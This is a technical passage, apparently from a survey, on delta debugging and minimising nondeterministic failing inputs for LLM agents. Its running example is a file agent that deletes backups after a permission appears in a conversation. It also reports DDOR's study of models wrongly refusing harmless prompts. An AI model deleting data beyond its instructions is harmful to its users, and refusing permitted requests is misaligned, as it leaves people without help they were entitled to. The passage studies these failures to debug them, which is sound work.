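The rule of 10 in 20 sets an absolute bar of 50 per cent. This bar is easy to state and to interpret, because an input that meets it causes the failure at least half the time, but it ignores how often the original input fails. A rule of 18 in 20 would reject the file agent's full input 99.6 per cent of the time. A rule of 3 in 20 would be too lenient. A candidate that fails 20 per cent of the time would pass it about four times in five, and the search would remove pieces 3 and 6 along with everything else.

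A second option is to set the required failure rate relative to the original input's. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) does this for two simulated machines: an industrial elevator system whose dispatching program makes random choices, and a small robot that steers by camera around a race circuit. The basic algorithm runs each candidate 30 times and compares its number of failures with the original's using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for differences between two counts. It also compares their odds of failure (failing runs divided by passing runs), and tolerates a candidate if the odds ratio, the original's odds divided by the candidate's, is below 1.68. If the original failed in 18 of 30 runs, a candidate needs at least 15 failures to meet this limit. A further test checks that the failures resemble the original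 ones.

The odds-ratio limit matters because a lack of significant difference is weak evidence that two failure rates are equal. If the original input fails in 5 of 30 runs and the candidate fails in none of 30, Fisher's test gives p = 0.052. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a search that relied on significance alone would accept the candidate.

The search also has to compare each candidate with the original input. If it compared each candidate with the current input instead, every acceptance could lower the failure probability a little further. Four acceptances that each reduced the odds of failure by the full tolerance, a factor of 1.68, would lower the failure probability from 60 per cent to 16 per cent.

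A candidate can also fail more often than the original. Valle and colleagues report that this happened with their reduced inputs in every scenario. They suggest that random delays and choices are more likely to divert the system from the failure in a longer simulation. The same could happen with an agent if an irrelevant tool output sometimes sends it off to another task before it reaches the backups. A threshold based on the original's failure rate should therefore only be a minimum.

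The third option compares the candidate with a baseline, the agent's failure rate when all the suspect pieces are missing. For the file agent that rate is 20 per cent. Unlike the other two options, this comparison can show whether the remaining pieces contribute to the failure at all. On its own, though, it is too lenient. With enough runs, an input that fails 35 per cent of the time will test as clearly above the baseline, even though it has lost more than half of the increase in failure rate that pieces 3 and 6 produced.

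For a rare unsafe action, the best threshold is one set relative to the full input's failure rate, but never below the baseline rate. Suppose the full input leads to the deletion in 2 per cent of runs, and the baseline is 0.1 per cent. An absolute threshold suited to common failures would reject every candidate, and 20 runs of the full input would contain no failures about two times in three. It is better to require at least two failures in 200 runs. This rule accepts a candidate that still fails at 2 per cent about 91 per cent of the time, and one that has dropped to the baseline about 1.7 per cent of the time. It does not ensure that the failure rate is preserved, because a candidate that fails at 1 per cent still passes about six times in ten. Passing therefore shows that the failure survived the reduction, but gives little information about how much less often it now occurs.

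The developer must measure the original input's failure rate from new runs and exclude the recorded incident, since the input is under investigation only because that run failed. Counting that failure along with 19 new runs that pass would suggest a rate of 5 per cent, when the real rate may be far lower.

### ND3MIN

Clapp, Bastani and colleagues (2016) worked out what an acceptance rule can guarantee in *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*. They wanted to shorten sequences of random taps on an Android phone. A testing tool called Monkey produces 500 taps that at some point open a certain screen, and a developer wants a short sequence that opens the same screen. Their test looks for a wanted state instead of a failure, but the mathematics is the same because each run gives a yes or a no with a fixed but unknown probability. For an agent, a yes would mean that the run contains the unsafe action.

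One of their apps, for food delivery, shows why a single run is not enough to judge a smaller input. In about half of fresh installations, the app opens with a dialog asking for the user's address. Without the dialog, one tap at the bottom of the home screen opens the login page. With it, reaching that page takes two taps, and the second must land elsewhere because the on-screen keyboard has moved the layout. The search returned three taps that work in both cases. If the dialog is missing, the first tap opens the login page and the other two land on inactive areas. If the dialog appears, the first tap types a space into it, the second dismisses it, and the third opens the login page.

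The single tap works about half the time, so it would often pass a threshold of 50 per cent but almost never one of 90 per cent. The smallest input therefore depends on the threshold. A high threshold keeps pieces that matter only in some runs, so some of them will look useless to a reader who examines a single run.

The algorithm, ND3MIN (non-deterministic delta debugging minimisation), keeps the structure of ddmin but replaces its single test of each candidate input with a rule based on repeated runs. Each run starts a new emulator, installs the app, replays the taps and records whether the target screen opened. In the experiments, a candidate had to open the target screen in at least 18 of 20 runs.

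Before the search starts, the program runs the original sequence 20 times and stops if fewer than 15 runs succeed. It then follows ddmin, applying the rule to every block and complement. Its only other change to ddmin is to cut the sequence into five blocks instead of two, both at the start and whenever a block passes on its own.

The algorithm leaves open which candidate gets its runs first, and Clapp and colleagues use that freedom to spread the runs over 15 emulators.

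On a deterministic app, the result is 1-minimal. For other apps, the natural goal would be a sequence that succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time and falls below 90 per cent when any one tap is removed. No fixed number of runs can certify this, because removing a tap may leave the true success rate below 90 per cent by a gap whose size nobody knows in advance. As the gap shrinks, the number of runs needed to detect it grows without limit. The standard error of a measured rate near 0.9 is about 0.3/√n after n runs, so a gap of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only after 3,600 runs, and a gap of a tenth of a point only after 360,000.

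Clapp and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. A sequence is approximately 1-minimal, for a required rate p_b and a tolerance ε, if

- its own success probability is at least p_b − ε, and
- every sequence obtained by removing one tap has a success probability below p_b.

In the paper's example, 18 successes in 20 runs give p_b = 0.9, and ε is set to 0.05. The minimised sequence should then succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, and removing any single tap should leave a sequence that succeeds less than 90 per cent of the time. One odd consequence is that a sequence with an 86 per cent success rate qualifies even if removing one tap would raise the rate to 89 per cent.

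### What a pass proves

If a candidate passes the rule, how likely is it that its true probability is at least 0.85? The answer depends on how common good and bad candidates are to begin with. Clapp and colleagues estimated this from a trial search on nine screens of two apps, which tested 402 different sequences. The estimate gives a prior, a probability Pr(p) for each possible success rate p before any runs of a particular candidate. Bayes' theorem then gives

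Pr(p ≥ 0.85 | pass) = Σ_{p ≥ 0.85} A(p)·Pr(p) / Σ_{all p} A(p)·Pr(p),

where A(p) is the chance that a candidate with success rate p scores 18 or more in 20. With their prior, the result is above 0.95.

That figure depends a good deal on the prior. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, the same calculation would give about 0.81. The prior was similar to the distribution found in 3,490 sequences from the later experiments, so it carried over from two Android apps to others. It would not necessarily carry over to agents, whose failure probabilities may lie in the middle of the range more often. A developer would have to build a new prior from an earlier search on the same kind of agent.

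A similar calculation covers the second half of the definition, that every tap in the result is needed. Before it stops, ND3MIN tests every sequence with one tap removed and rejects them all. There is a small probability q that a rejected sequence really reaches 0.9, so a result of l taps meets the requirement with probability (1 − q)ˡ, which falls as the result gets longer. In the published results, this probability is about 0.98 for one tap, 0.95 for three and 0.65 for 25.

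The first half of the definition is hard to guarantee when the search makes many decisions. Each accepting verdict is right with probability 0.95, but the search relies on a chain of verdicts, so after 20 of them the naive guarantee has fallen to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Real searches may go wrong much less often, but Clapp and colleagues found a tighter bound hard to derive. Instead, when the search has finished, they run the final sequence another 20 times and apply the same rule. Errors don't accumulate in this check because it happens only once and its runs played no part in choosing the sequence. A sequence that passes has a true success rate of at least 0.85 with probability above 0.95.

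They tried the method on 28 screens in seven popular apps from the Google Play store and 21 screens in four open-source apps, with two ways of scheduling the runs. The 500 taps shrank to an average of between three and five. With the first schedule, 46 of the 49 final sequences scored at least 18 in the final check, and with the second, 44 did. Eleven of the 49 were empty because the app opens the target screen as soon as it starts, so these could hardly fail. Of the other 38, 35 passed with the first schedule and 33 with the second. The worst sequence reached its screen in seven of 20 runs.

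By the same calculation, the probability that the true rate is at least 0.85 is only 0.69 for a sequence that passes with a final score of exactly 18, compared with 0.99 for a score of 20. The overall figure is as high as 0.95 because most passing sequences score 19 or 20.

For the app's account-creation page, one search returned five taps, which scored 19 in the final check. Another returned four of those five, which scored 17. Clapp and colleagues ran each sequence 300 more times and estimated the true rates at about 0.89 and 0.84. These rates are just above and just below the tolerated 0.85, so a search with 20 runs per candidate picks between the two sequences largely by luck.

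To find out whether these repetitions were necessary, the authors further reduced the second schedule's 28 results for the Google Play apps, using ordinary delta debugging with one run per test. Eight became shorter. Their average number of successes in 20 runs fell from 17.25 to 9.38, and one sequence dropped from 18 to one. However, two of the eight lost a tap and still succeeded 18 times. In these cases, ND3MIN had probably rejected a candidate that was good enough and so kept an unnecessary tap.

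### Lucky candidates

The more candidates a minimiser tests, the more likely it is to keep one that failed unusually often by chance. A minimiser tests hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps those that seem to fail. Because the algorithm does not backtrack, every later reduction builds on any candidate it kept by mistake. *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, by Groce and Holmes, compares this to publication bias. If many teams study the same useless treatment and journals print only positive findings, some team will get a positive finding by chance, and readers will see only that one. Groce and Holmes often saw delta debugging start with a test that failed so reliably that they had not known it was nondeterministic, and end with one that failed once in 10 or 20 runs.

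Groce and Holmes reproduced the effect in a small simulation. A test consisted of 500 operations, each with a 1, 5 or 10 per cent chance of behaving nondeterministically, so almost every run of the whole test was nondeterministic. Ordinary delta debugging cut the test to two operations, which behaved nondeterministically in about 20 per cent of runs. Groce and Holmes then required each candidate to behave nondeterministically in at least 50 of 100 runs. The final test was slightly longer, but its true rate was still well below 50 per cent. A candidate with a true rate of 40 per cent has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing, but a search that tries hundreds of such candidates will accept several.

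The search can instead run each candidate in batches of ten. It rejects a candidate at once if fewer than five runs in a batch are positive, and accepts it only if ten batches in a row succeed. In the simulation this produced a test with a rate close to 60 per cent, and needed fewer runs in total because most bad candidates were rejected early. On a real test of 287 calls to a Python library for the Redis database, which behaved nondeterministically about half the time, ordinary delta debugging left 16 calls and a rate of 24 per cent. The rule of 50 in 100 took over 33 minutes and ended with a rate below 24 per cent. Ten batches of ten took just over ten minutes and left 14 calls with a rate above 24 per cent.

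Part of this success comes from the rule being much stricter than it looks. A candidate with a true failure rate of exactly 50 per cent passes ten such batches less than 1 per cent of the time, and one at 60 per cent passes about 16 per cent of the time. For the file agent, the rule would reject the correct answer, {3, 6}, five times out of six. A milder rule would suit the file agent better. Requiring at least four failures in each of three batches of ten would accept a 60 per cent candidate about 84 per cent of the time and a 20 per cent candidate about 0.2 per cent of the time, and it would reject most of the bad candidates after the first ten runs.

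The faster of Valle and colleagues' two main algorithms can return to earlier inputs. It provisionally accepts a candidate after one failing run that resembles the original failure, and stores it in an archive as unverified. When a later candidate does not fail on its single run, the program runs it 30 times. If the candidate does not meet the acceptance threshold, the program works back through the archive, running each input 30 times unless it has already done so, until one meets it. It verifies the final result in the same way. A wrong acceptance therefore adds running time but does not decide the outcome. In their experiments, this algorithm had a lower median running time than the one that tests every candidate 30 times, but they still recommend the latter for systems whose outcomes vary a great deal.

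Even with replication or backtracking, the winning candidate's score tends to overstate its true failure probability. The rule of ten in twenty accepts a candidate with a true failure probability of 40 per cent about a quarter of the time. That candidate's accepted samples show an average failure rate of 54 per cent, because the rule discards any sample with fewer than ten failures. For a candidate at 60 per cent, the distortion is smaller because few samples fall below the threshold, and the accepted ones average 63 per cent. The developer sees only the score and cannot tell which of the two candidates produced it.

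The reported failure rate should therefore come from fresh runs of the final input, not the runs that selected it. Twenty fresh runs are enough to catch a lost failure, since {4, 5, 6} would pass the rule a second time only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A usable estimate of the rate needs more runs, since even 60 failures in 100 fresh runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 50 to 70 per cent. The developer should also fix the number of fresh runs beforehand and accept the result. Repeating the check until it succeeds, or trying one stored input after another, uses the check to select an input again, so the input that finally passes needs new runs of its own.

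### Stored verdicts

Twelve of the 28 verdicts in the file-agent search repeated earlier rejections. Reusing a stored verdict saves 20 runs. It also makes one of the two kinds of error more likely and the other less likely.

Each time the search retests a bad candidate, that candidate gets another chance to be accepted by luck. Repeating all 24 rejected tests with new runs would double the chance of at least one wrong acceptance, from about 3 to 6 per cent. Storing the verdicts prevents this but makes every wrong rejection permanent, whereas a new test would accept a candidate with a 60 per cent failure rate 87 per cent of the time. Wrong acceptances are the more harmful error, so it makes sense to store rejections during the search and, at the end, retest only the final input with each single piece removed. For {3, 5, 6}, that means three tests with new runs. The test of {3, 6} would then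 probably lead to its acceptance, removing piece 5.

Stored acceptances need more caution, because looking one up again cannot reveal that it was due to luck. Groce and Holmes's replications and the final check both rerun the same input, so the program has to bypass its stored verdicts for them.

Errors spread further if the search assumes monotonicity and skips every subset of a rejected candidate. Suppose it wrongly rejects the input made of pieces 3 to 8. It then treats every subset of those pieces as harmless, including {3, 6}. It can still drop pieces 7 and 8, and later 1, 4 and 5, but it can never drop both 1 and 2, because the remaining pieces would form a subset it has already ruled out. It ends at {2, 3, 6}. With ordinary stored verdicts, the same mistake would have blocked only one candidate, and the search would have found another way to {3, 6}.

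## Cutting prompts, tool outputs and conversations into removable pieces

In the file-agent search, each piece was a whole conversation turn or a whole tool output, so the result {3, 6} shows only that the deletion depends on something in turn 3 and something in file 6. If turn 3 has twelve sentences, a reader still has to find the one that gives permission. A search over sentences would find that sentence automatically, but it would have many more pieces to test, and each candidate takes 20 runs.

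Whether an input is 1-minimal depends on how it is divided into pieces. An input that is 1-minimal when divided into turns may still contain hundreds of removable sentences, and two developers who divide the same input differently can get different results that are both correct.

Smaller pieces also make the result less certain, because the search can make an error on each one. At the error rate that Clapp and colleagues calculated for taps, a result of 60 words would have about a 36 per cent chance of containing no unnecessary words.

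### Hierarchical delta debugging

A search can vary the size of the pieces by starting with large ones and dividing only those it cannot remove. Misherghi and Su (2006) developed this method, hierarchical delta debugging, in *HDD* for inputs with a nested structure, which they treat as trees. In a C program, the top level holds functions and global variables, the next level holds the statements inside each function, and lower levels hold the parts of each statement. The algorithm has four steps.

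1. Run ddmin on the nodes at the top level.
2. Delete every node that ddmin dropped, along with everything below it.
3. Go down one level and run ddmin on all the nodes that remain there, whichever parents they belong to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no lower levels.

Some nodes can't be deleted without breaking the grammar. A `while` loop needs a condition, for example, so the tool replaces the condition with `0`. Substitutes like this keep every candidate grammatical, so the search wastes fewer tests on inputs that the compiler rejects.

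The table compares the number of tests and the size of the result for three programs that crashed GCC and one XML file that crashed Mozilla. HDD* repeats the whole HDD search until it can remove nothing more.

| Original input | ddmin | HDD | HDD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 277 tokens | 680 tests, 53 tokens left | 86 tests, 51 left | 164 tests, 51 left |
| Program, 420 tokens | 3,727 tests, 102 left | 144 tests, 57 left | 304 tests, 19 left |
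| Program, 25,011 tokens | 1,743 tests, 62 left | 191 tests, 61 left | 327 tests, 58 left |
| XML file, 433 lines | 1,092 tests, 92 lines left | 124 tests, 8 left | 167 tests, 8 left |

Misherghi and Su first ran ddmin on the XML file character by character. It had made little progress after a day, so they reran it on whole lines. Many of the 92 lines it returned were opening and closing tags that had nothing to do with the crash. The result was still 1-minimal, because removing an opening tag without its closing tag leaves a file that the browser can't parse. HDD removes the two tags together as one node.

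The second program shows why repeating the search can help. It declares its variables at a higher level of the tree than the expressions that use them. On the first pass, HDD could not remove the declarations because the program would no longer have compiled. It then removed most of the expressions further down, which left the declarations unused, but it had already passed their level, so they remained until the second pass removed them. HDD* guarantees that no single node of the final tree can be removed without losing the failure, a property that Misherghi and Su call 1-tree-minimality.

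How many tests HDD saves over ddmin depends on the shape of the tree. If the tree is balanced and only one child of each surviving node matters, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the input's size. If the input is a flat list, HDD does the same work as ddmin.

### An agent's input as a tree

An agent's input divides naturally into messages (turns and tool outputs), sections within a message, sentences and words. Suppose an input has 40 messages, each with five sections of six 15-word sentences, for a total of 18,000 words, and the failure depends on one sentence in each of two messages. Working down level by level and removing one piece at a time takes 40 tests for the messages, 10 for the sections of the two remaining messages, 12 for the sentences and 30 for the words, or 92 in total. A single pass over all the words would take 18,000 tests. At 20 runs per test, that is 1,840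 runs compared with 360,000. ddmin would need far fewer than 18,000 tests on the words, but most of its blocks would start and end in the middle of a sentence.

Stopping at sentences would save 600 of the 1,840 runs. This is sensible for most investigations, since a reader who sees the sentence that gave permission rarely needs to know which of its words were essential.

Dependencies between distant messages cause the same problem as the variable declarations. If turn 3 reads "you don't need to ask before deleting anything in that folder", it relies on an earlier turn that named the folder. The first pass may keep both turns. If the search later cuts "in that folder", the earlier turn becomes unnecessary, but only another pass from the top can remove it. Each extra pass also tests more candidates, which increases the chance of accepting one by luck.

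### Prompts: grammar and cross-references

When a cut breaks a program, the compiler rejects it and the test is unresolved. A language model answers almost any text, so a damaged prompt still produces a pass or a fail. If the search cuts turn 3 down to "not need ask deleting", for example, the file agent may ask the user what they mean. The failure check then records a pass, and the search restores the removed words as if the failure depended on them, even though the agent was responding to the broken grammar.

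Words that carry little information can affect the model in this way. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) deleted punctuation, articles and other common function words from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Scores fell consistently on both, especially on BABILong-4k. They fell even when GPT-4o chose which of these words to delete. The experiments measured knowledge and reasoning rather than unsafe actions, but they suggest that a word-level search will sometimes keep an article or a comma that doesn't help a reader understand the failure.

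Deleting a word can also introduce a cause of failure that was not in the original input. If the search removes "not" from "Do not delete the backups", the agent deletes them because the prompt now tells it to. The shortened prompt fails more reliably than the original, so the search accepts it. Treating a negation and its verb as one piece prevents this particular mistake, as does removing only whole sentences.

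Sentences are safer, but they still depend on one another. "The same applies to the second folder" makes no sense without the sentence before it, and an instruction to skip step 4 refers to a different step if the search deletes step 2 and the software renumbers the list. A developer can keep the original numbers and join sentences that refer to each other into one piece. If a piece contains too many sentences, though, the search has to keep all of them even when the failure depends on only one.

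### Tool outputs: valid structure and matching calls

Tool outputs often come in a strict format such as JSON. Cutting one at arbitrary points can separate paired brackets or quotation marks, leaving text that the agent's software may be unable to read. The search can avoid this by removing complete elements of the structure. In a directory listing, for example, it can first remove the entries for whole files, then single details such as a file's size or date.

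Misherghi and Su handled all XML files with one program of fewer than 150 lines, and a JSON version need not be much longer. Agents also read logs, web pages and the output of other programs, each in its own format. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) notes that adapting a reducer to each format by hand takes time and expertise, and uses a language model to write the reducer instead. Mistakes in such a reducer mostly waste tests, because the failure check still determines which candidates are accepted.

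A shortened tool output can have a valid format and still contradict itself. If a file listing starts with "12 files, 80 GB" and the search leaves only three entries, the agent may look for the other nine. With live tools, it may also find files on the disk that the shortened listing omits. The search should recalculate totals where it can, or remove them along with the entries they describe.

Each tool output also belongs to a call, and APIs for hosted models commonly reject a request that contains one without the other. The simplest solution is to treat the two as one piece, but the call may contain something important, such as the agent's stated reason for looking at the backups, and the search can't separate this from the output. To test the output alone, the developer can keep the call and replace the output with a short neutral result. An empty result would mislead the agent, as it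 does in tool replay.

### Conversation turns: speakers and stale replies

Chat models normally receive conversations in which user and assistant turns alternate. If the search removes one assistant turn, two user turns end up next to each other. Some serving software rejects such a conversation, and some merges the two turns, which changes the input in an unintended way. Treating each user turn and its reply as one piece keeps the turns alternating and halves the number of pieces.

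Later replies can still refer to text that the search has removed. Suppose the user gave permission in turn 3 and the assistant replied, "Understood, I won't ask before deleting anything." If the search removes turn 3 but keeps the reply, the agent still reads that it has promised not to ask, so it deletes the backups as often as before. The resulting input does cause the failure, but a reader would conclude that the agent had given itself permission.

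Removing the turn and its reply together solves this case, but not one in which the assistant mentions the permission again ten turns later. The developer could have the model regenerate all the later replies after each cut. This keeps the conversation coherent, but it takes many more model calls, and the new replies may lead the conversation in a different direction. It also tests whether a conversation that began without the permission would lead to a deletion, rather than whether the recorded conversation still would. For an incident investigation, keeping the recorded replies and searching them for references to removed text is usually the better compromise. Cutting a trajectory off after a given step avoids stale replies, because every remaining turn keeps everything that came before it, but it can only remove turns from the end.

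Recordings of web sessions are the closest case researchers have tested. Hammoudi, Burg and colleagues used ddmin to shorten recorded sequences of clicks and key presses that made web applications fail (*On the Use of Delta Debugging to Reduce Recordings and Facilitate Debugging*, 2015). Their tool marks a shortened recording as unresolved if removing one event makes a later one impossible, such as a click on a button that no longer appears. Developers can also protect required events from removal, such as entering a user name and password, and reset the application's database before each test.

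The 30 recordings, based on faulty code that programmers had posted on the forum Stack Overflow, shrank to an average of 17.1 per cent of their original length. In these recordings, a click on a missing button stops the replay. Invalid cuts are harder to detect in an agent's conversation, because the test can still return an ordinary-looking verdict when an assistant turn answers a missing question.

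### Deletion and replacement

Deleting a piece removes its content, but it also shortens the input and moves everything after it. If the failure disappears, any of these changes may be the cause. Replacing the piece with neutral text of the same length keeps everything else in place, so a developer can be more confident that a change in failure probability came from removing the content.

How much this matters depends on how strongly length alone affects a model, and the measurements conflict. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text in a set of tasks with whitespace. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B still did worse as the input grew, although the drop was smaller than with ordinary text. The result held after controlling for the distance between the evidence and the question. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance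 Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many small items. Adding neutral sentences lengthened the average item from about 136 tokens to 326, but success rates stayed broadly similar.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the filler, which may partly explain the conflict. Its tests included masking, which leaves the filler in place but stops the model from attending to it. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows on MMLU.

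| Filler around the question | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

In a separate retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of filler, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible had no effect. The paper attributes this to the long gaps that masking creates between positions, which models never encounter in training. It therefore warns against treating the drop as an effect of length. Whitespace had no such effect at 2,048 tokens, so a filler that looks safe in a short test may still lower accuracy in a long one.

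These results suggest that ordinary text is a better replacement for removed pieces than blanks or masks. They come mostly from small models answering test questions, so they don't show how much length changes the probability of an unsafe action.

The order of the text also matters. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell which parts of a document are missing when they see both the original and a shortened copy. Putting the instructions after the documents instead of before them lowered the scores of all three models on poems and number sequences, but not on code changes from GitHub. ddmin never reorders pieces, but deleting some changes which of the remaining pieces are next to each other. If the search drops pieces 7 and 8, the file that describes the backups as temporary moves to the end of the removable text, where it may have more or less influence than before.

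Replacing a piece with neutral text keeps the input long, so it doesn't get easier to read, and every run costs as much as a run on the original. The neutral text may also distract an agent, as a paragraph about the weather would in the middle of a storage task. For a tool output, a better substitute is a real output from the same tool about unrelated files.

The two methods work well in sequence. The developer can first delete pieces to find a short input, then return to the full original and replace each surviving piece in turn. For {3, 6}, this adds only two tests. If replacing piece 3 in the full input lowers the failure probability from 60 per cent to about 20, the permission mattered at the original length too. If the probability stays at 60 per cent, either another piece has the same effect in the full input, or piece 3 matters only in the shortened version.

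### DDOR: minimising prompts that models wrongly refuse

*DDOR* applies the sentence-then-word approach to six language models. It minimises harmless prompts that a model refuses because they resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a background Python process. These failures are wrongful refusals, so the results do not directly show how well the method works on unsafe actions.

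The search first cuts the prompt into sentences. When only one sentence is left, it cuts that sentence into words. At each stage it uses the complement-only form of ddmin and keeps the first shorter prompt that the model still refuses.

According to DDOR, each candidate gets one query at temperature zero, and a small judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal. Each step therefore depends on a single verdict, although batch effects can still change a reply at temperature zero.

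The rule for moving on to words also falls short when a refusal depends on two sentences together, because the search never gets down to one sentence and returns both whole. The file agent's failure needs two pieces, so this scheme would never have cut either into words, whereas HDD would have divided both.

The six models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma-3-1B. DDOR measured how many model calls and tokens the search used on two collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On XSTest, a collection written by hand, the search averaged 10.57 calls per prompt and used 6.12 times as many tokens as the original prompts. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a larger collection that language models generated, it averaged 17.66 calls per prompt and used 9.34 times as many tokens as the original prompts.

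The search needed few calls because the prompts are short, averaging 8.45 words in XSTest and 18.43 in OR-Bench. It used about one call per word, so trying to remove the words one by one would have taken roughly as many. Running each candidate 20 times would raise the OR-Bench average to about 353 calls for an 18-word prompt.

For GPT-5, the search produced 994 fragments from OR-Bench, and DDOR reports that all of them concerned safety-related subjects. Some are single words or natural phrases. Others combine words from distant parts of a sentence, such as "some questionable methods taxes?", from which a reader can tell the topic but not what the user asked.

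DDOR then repaired the prompts by giving GPT-4o each original prompt and its fragment, and allowing it to reword only the fragment. In the Python example, "kill" became "terminate" and the model answered the question. For comparison, GPT-4o also rewrote whole prompts without being told which words had triggered the refusal. The table gives averages over the six models. Similarity compares numerical representations of the old and new prompts, and is 1 when the representations point in the same direction.

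| Collection | Method | Prompts no longer refused | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Reword the fragment | 52.0% | 0.89 |
| OR-Bench | Rewrite the whole prompt | 63.9% | 0.83 |
| XSTest | Reword the fragment | 86.4% | 0.80 |
| XSTest | Rewrite the whole prompt | 82.8% | 0.79 |

On OR-Bench, rewording only the fragment kept prompts closer to their original meaning than full rewriting did, but the share of prompts repaired was about 12 percentage points lower. DDOR attributes this to full rewriting replacing every sensitive term, whereas a targeted edit can leave other triggers in place. The search returns only one fragment per prompt, even if several would each cause a refusal, just as ddmin kept only one of the Mozilla page's selection menus.

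The advantage on XSTest is less certain, because the models refused few of its prompts. GPT-5's repair rates of 83.33 and 77.78 per cent, for example, match 15 and 14 successes out of 18. Gemma-3-1B did better with full rewriting.

DDOR also tested Aider, a coding assistant, running GPT-5-mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests that DDOR had built around the fragments, and rewording the fragments fixed 121 of those refusals, or 63 per cent.

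### Worked examples and skill descriptions

Two other projects used minimisation to find out how much of a prompt a model needs to keep behaving correctly. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* studied few-shot examples, which show a model what its output should look like. The model had to break requests for short Python programs into numbered conditions and combine these in a logical formula. The examples took up 1,749 characters, and the search removed parts of them as long as the model's output on two test cases stayed the same. The search ran on six models at temperatures of 0 and 0.5.

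The twelve searches removed an average of 65.3 per cent of the characters, ranging from 38.4 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, both at temperature zero. Explanations of how one request related to the previous one lost the most, at 72.6 per cent of their characters, compared with 45.5 per cent for the text of the conditions and 42.6 per cent for the labels that identify each request. The models apparently relied more on the pattern of the examples than on the explanations around them.

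Larger models generally needed less text, with 4.3 percentage points more removed for every additional ten billion parameters, but size accounted for only about half of the variation. Temperature had no consistent effect. The evidence is narrow because every search started from the same examples and used the same two test cases.

The minimised examples usually worked on other models too, though often less well. Each of the six models received the examples that the other five had minimised, for 30 pairings in total. At temperature zero, 22 pairings gave valid output, with an average accuracy of 78.1 per cent, and eight reached 100 per cent. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairings gave valid output, with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent.

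Examples that kept more text tended to transfer better to other models. At temperature zero, the examples minimised on Gemma-2-9B kept about 90 tokens, and the other five models averaged 96.7 per cent with them. Those minimised on Llama-3.3-70B kept about 29 tokens, and the other models averaged only about 49 per cent. Those minimised on Qwen-2.5-32B produced no valid output on any other model. A developer who minimises an unsafe input on one model therefore has to retest the result on the next version. Even if the short input no longer triggers the failure there, the full original still may.

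*SkillReducer* minimises the short descriptions that an agent reads to decide which skill, or packaged set of instructions, suits a request. A language model splits each description into clauses that each express one idea, such as "JWT authentication". The method uses clauses rather than sentences because one sentence may combine several ideas, and rather than single words because few of them help the agent choose.

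ddmin then removes clauses for as long as a simulated agent still picks the right skill for every test request. The simulated agent chooses from six skills: the right one, four with similar descriptions, and one that a language model invented to be easily confused with it. After the search, the tool also shortens the wording of the clauses that are left.

SkillReducer shortened the descriptions of 600 skills by 48 per cent on average. For 429 of the skills, the original description was missing or very short, so SkillReducer first wrote a new one and measured the reduction from that. It compressed the other 171 descriptions directly, by 56.5 per cent.

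Many of the shortened descriptions failed a second check, which used a real coding agent, Claude Code. Sixty-four skills did not work even with their original descriptions. Of the other 536, only 252 still worked with the shortened version. The tool repaired 245 by restoring up to three deleted clauses in each, and returned to the original text for the last 39. Some of the failures may have come from the rewording rather than the deletions, but some cuts that passed in simulation clearly failed with the real agent. A search that replaces the file agent's tools with simulated ones runs the same risk.

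SkillReducer shortened the skills' main instructions differently. It used a language model to sort paragraphs into rules, examples, templates and background, then left the rules in the main text and moved most of the rest to separate files that the agent could open when needed. After this, 86 per cent of skills performed at least as well as before. Among those that did worse, a recurring problem was that an example had served as an unwritten rule. Likewise, an example of a cautious reply in an agent's prompt may be the only thing that makes the agent ask before deleting, so labelling it as an example does not show that it can be removed.

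Few studies cover the inputs most relevant to agent safety. No published work appears to have minimised instructions that an attacker planted in a tool output, or a conversation in which a failure developed over many turns. Huo and colleagues divide research on debugging agents from their trajectories into managing the records, finding the faulty step or component, and correcting the fault. Input minimisation is not one of these three areas, though it would belong within the second. No one seems to have published measurements of how often stale replies or mismatched tool outputs mislead a search.

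## Ranking the pieces before removing any

Hierarchical search saves tests by working from large pieces to small ones, but it starts without knowing which pieces matter. A developer can instead estimate, with little computation, how much each piece contributed to the failure, discard the least important ones all at once, and search only the rest. If 21 of 500 pieces remain, a pass that removes them one at a time takes 21 tests instead of 500. The estimate can come from the model's account of its reasoning, runs on random parts of the input, the network's internal weights, or a second model trained to recognise suspicious text.

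### Asking the model to cite its input

In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the University of California, Davis. ICSE (2026), a software engineering conference, scheduled the paper for 15 April in its industrial practice track.

Their program wraps each sentence or paragraph of the input in a semantic marker, a short code that a hash function computes from the text. An added instruction tells the model to quote the pieces it relies on, with their codes, before it answers. Because the same text always gives the same code, the program can hash each quotation and compare the codes to check that the model copied it correctly.

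The developer then labels each run as passing or failing. If the right answer is known, a person or a program compares the model's answer with it. If not, the developer runs the same input at least ten times and treats the most common answer as correct.

With labelled runs, the developer can use binary partitioning or suspiciousness scoring. Binary partitioning, which adapts ND3MIN, searches the cited pieces for a small subset that still produces the wrong answer. It counts a subset as failing if more than K of its N runs fail. Suspiciousness scoring just ranks the pieces, and it needs only runs on the full input.

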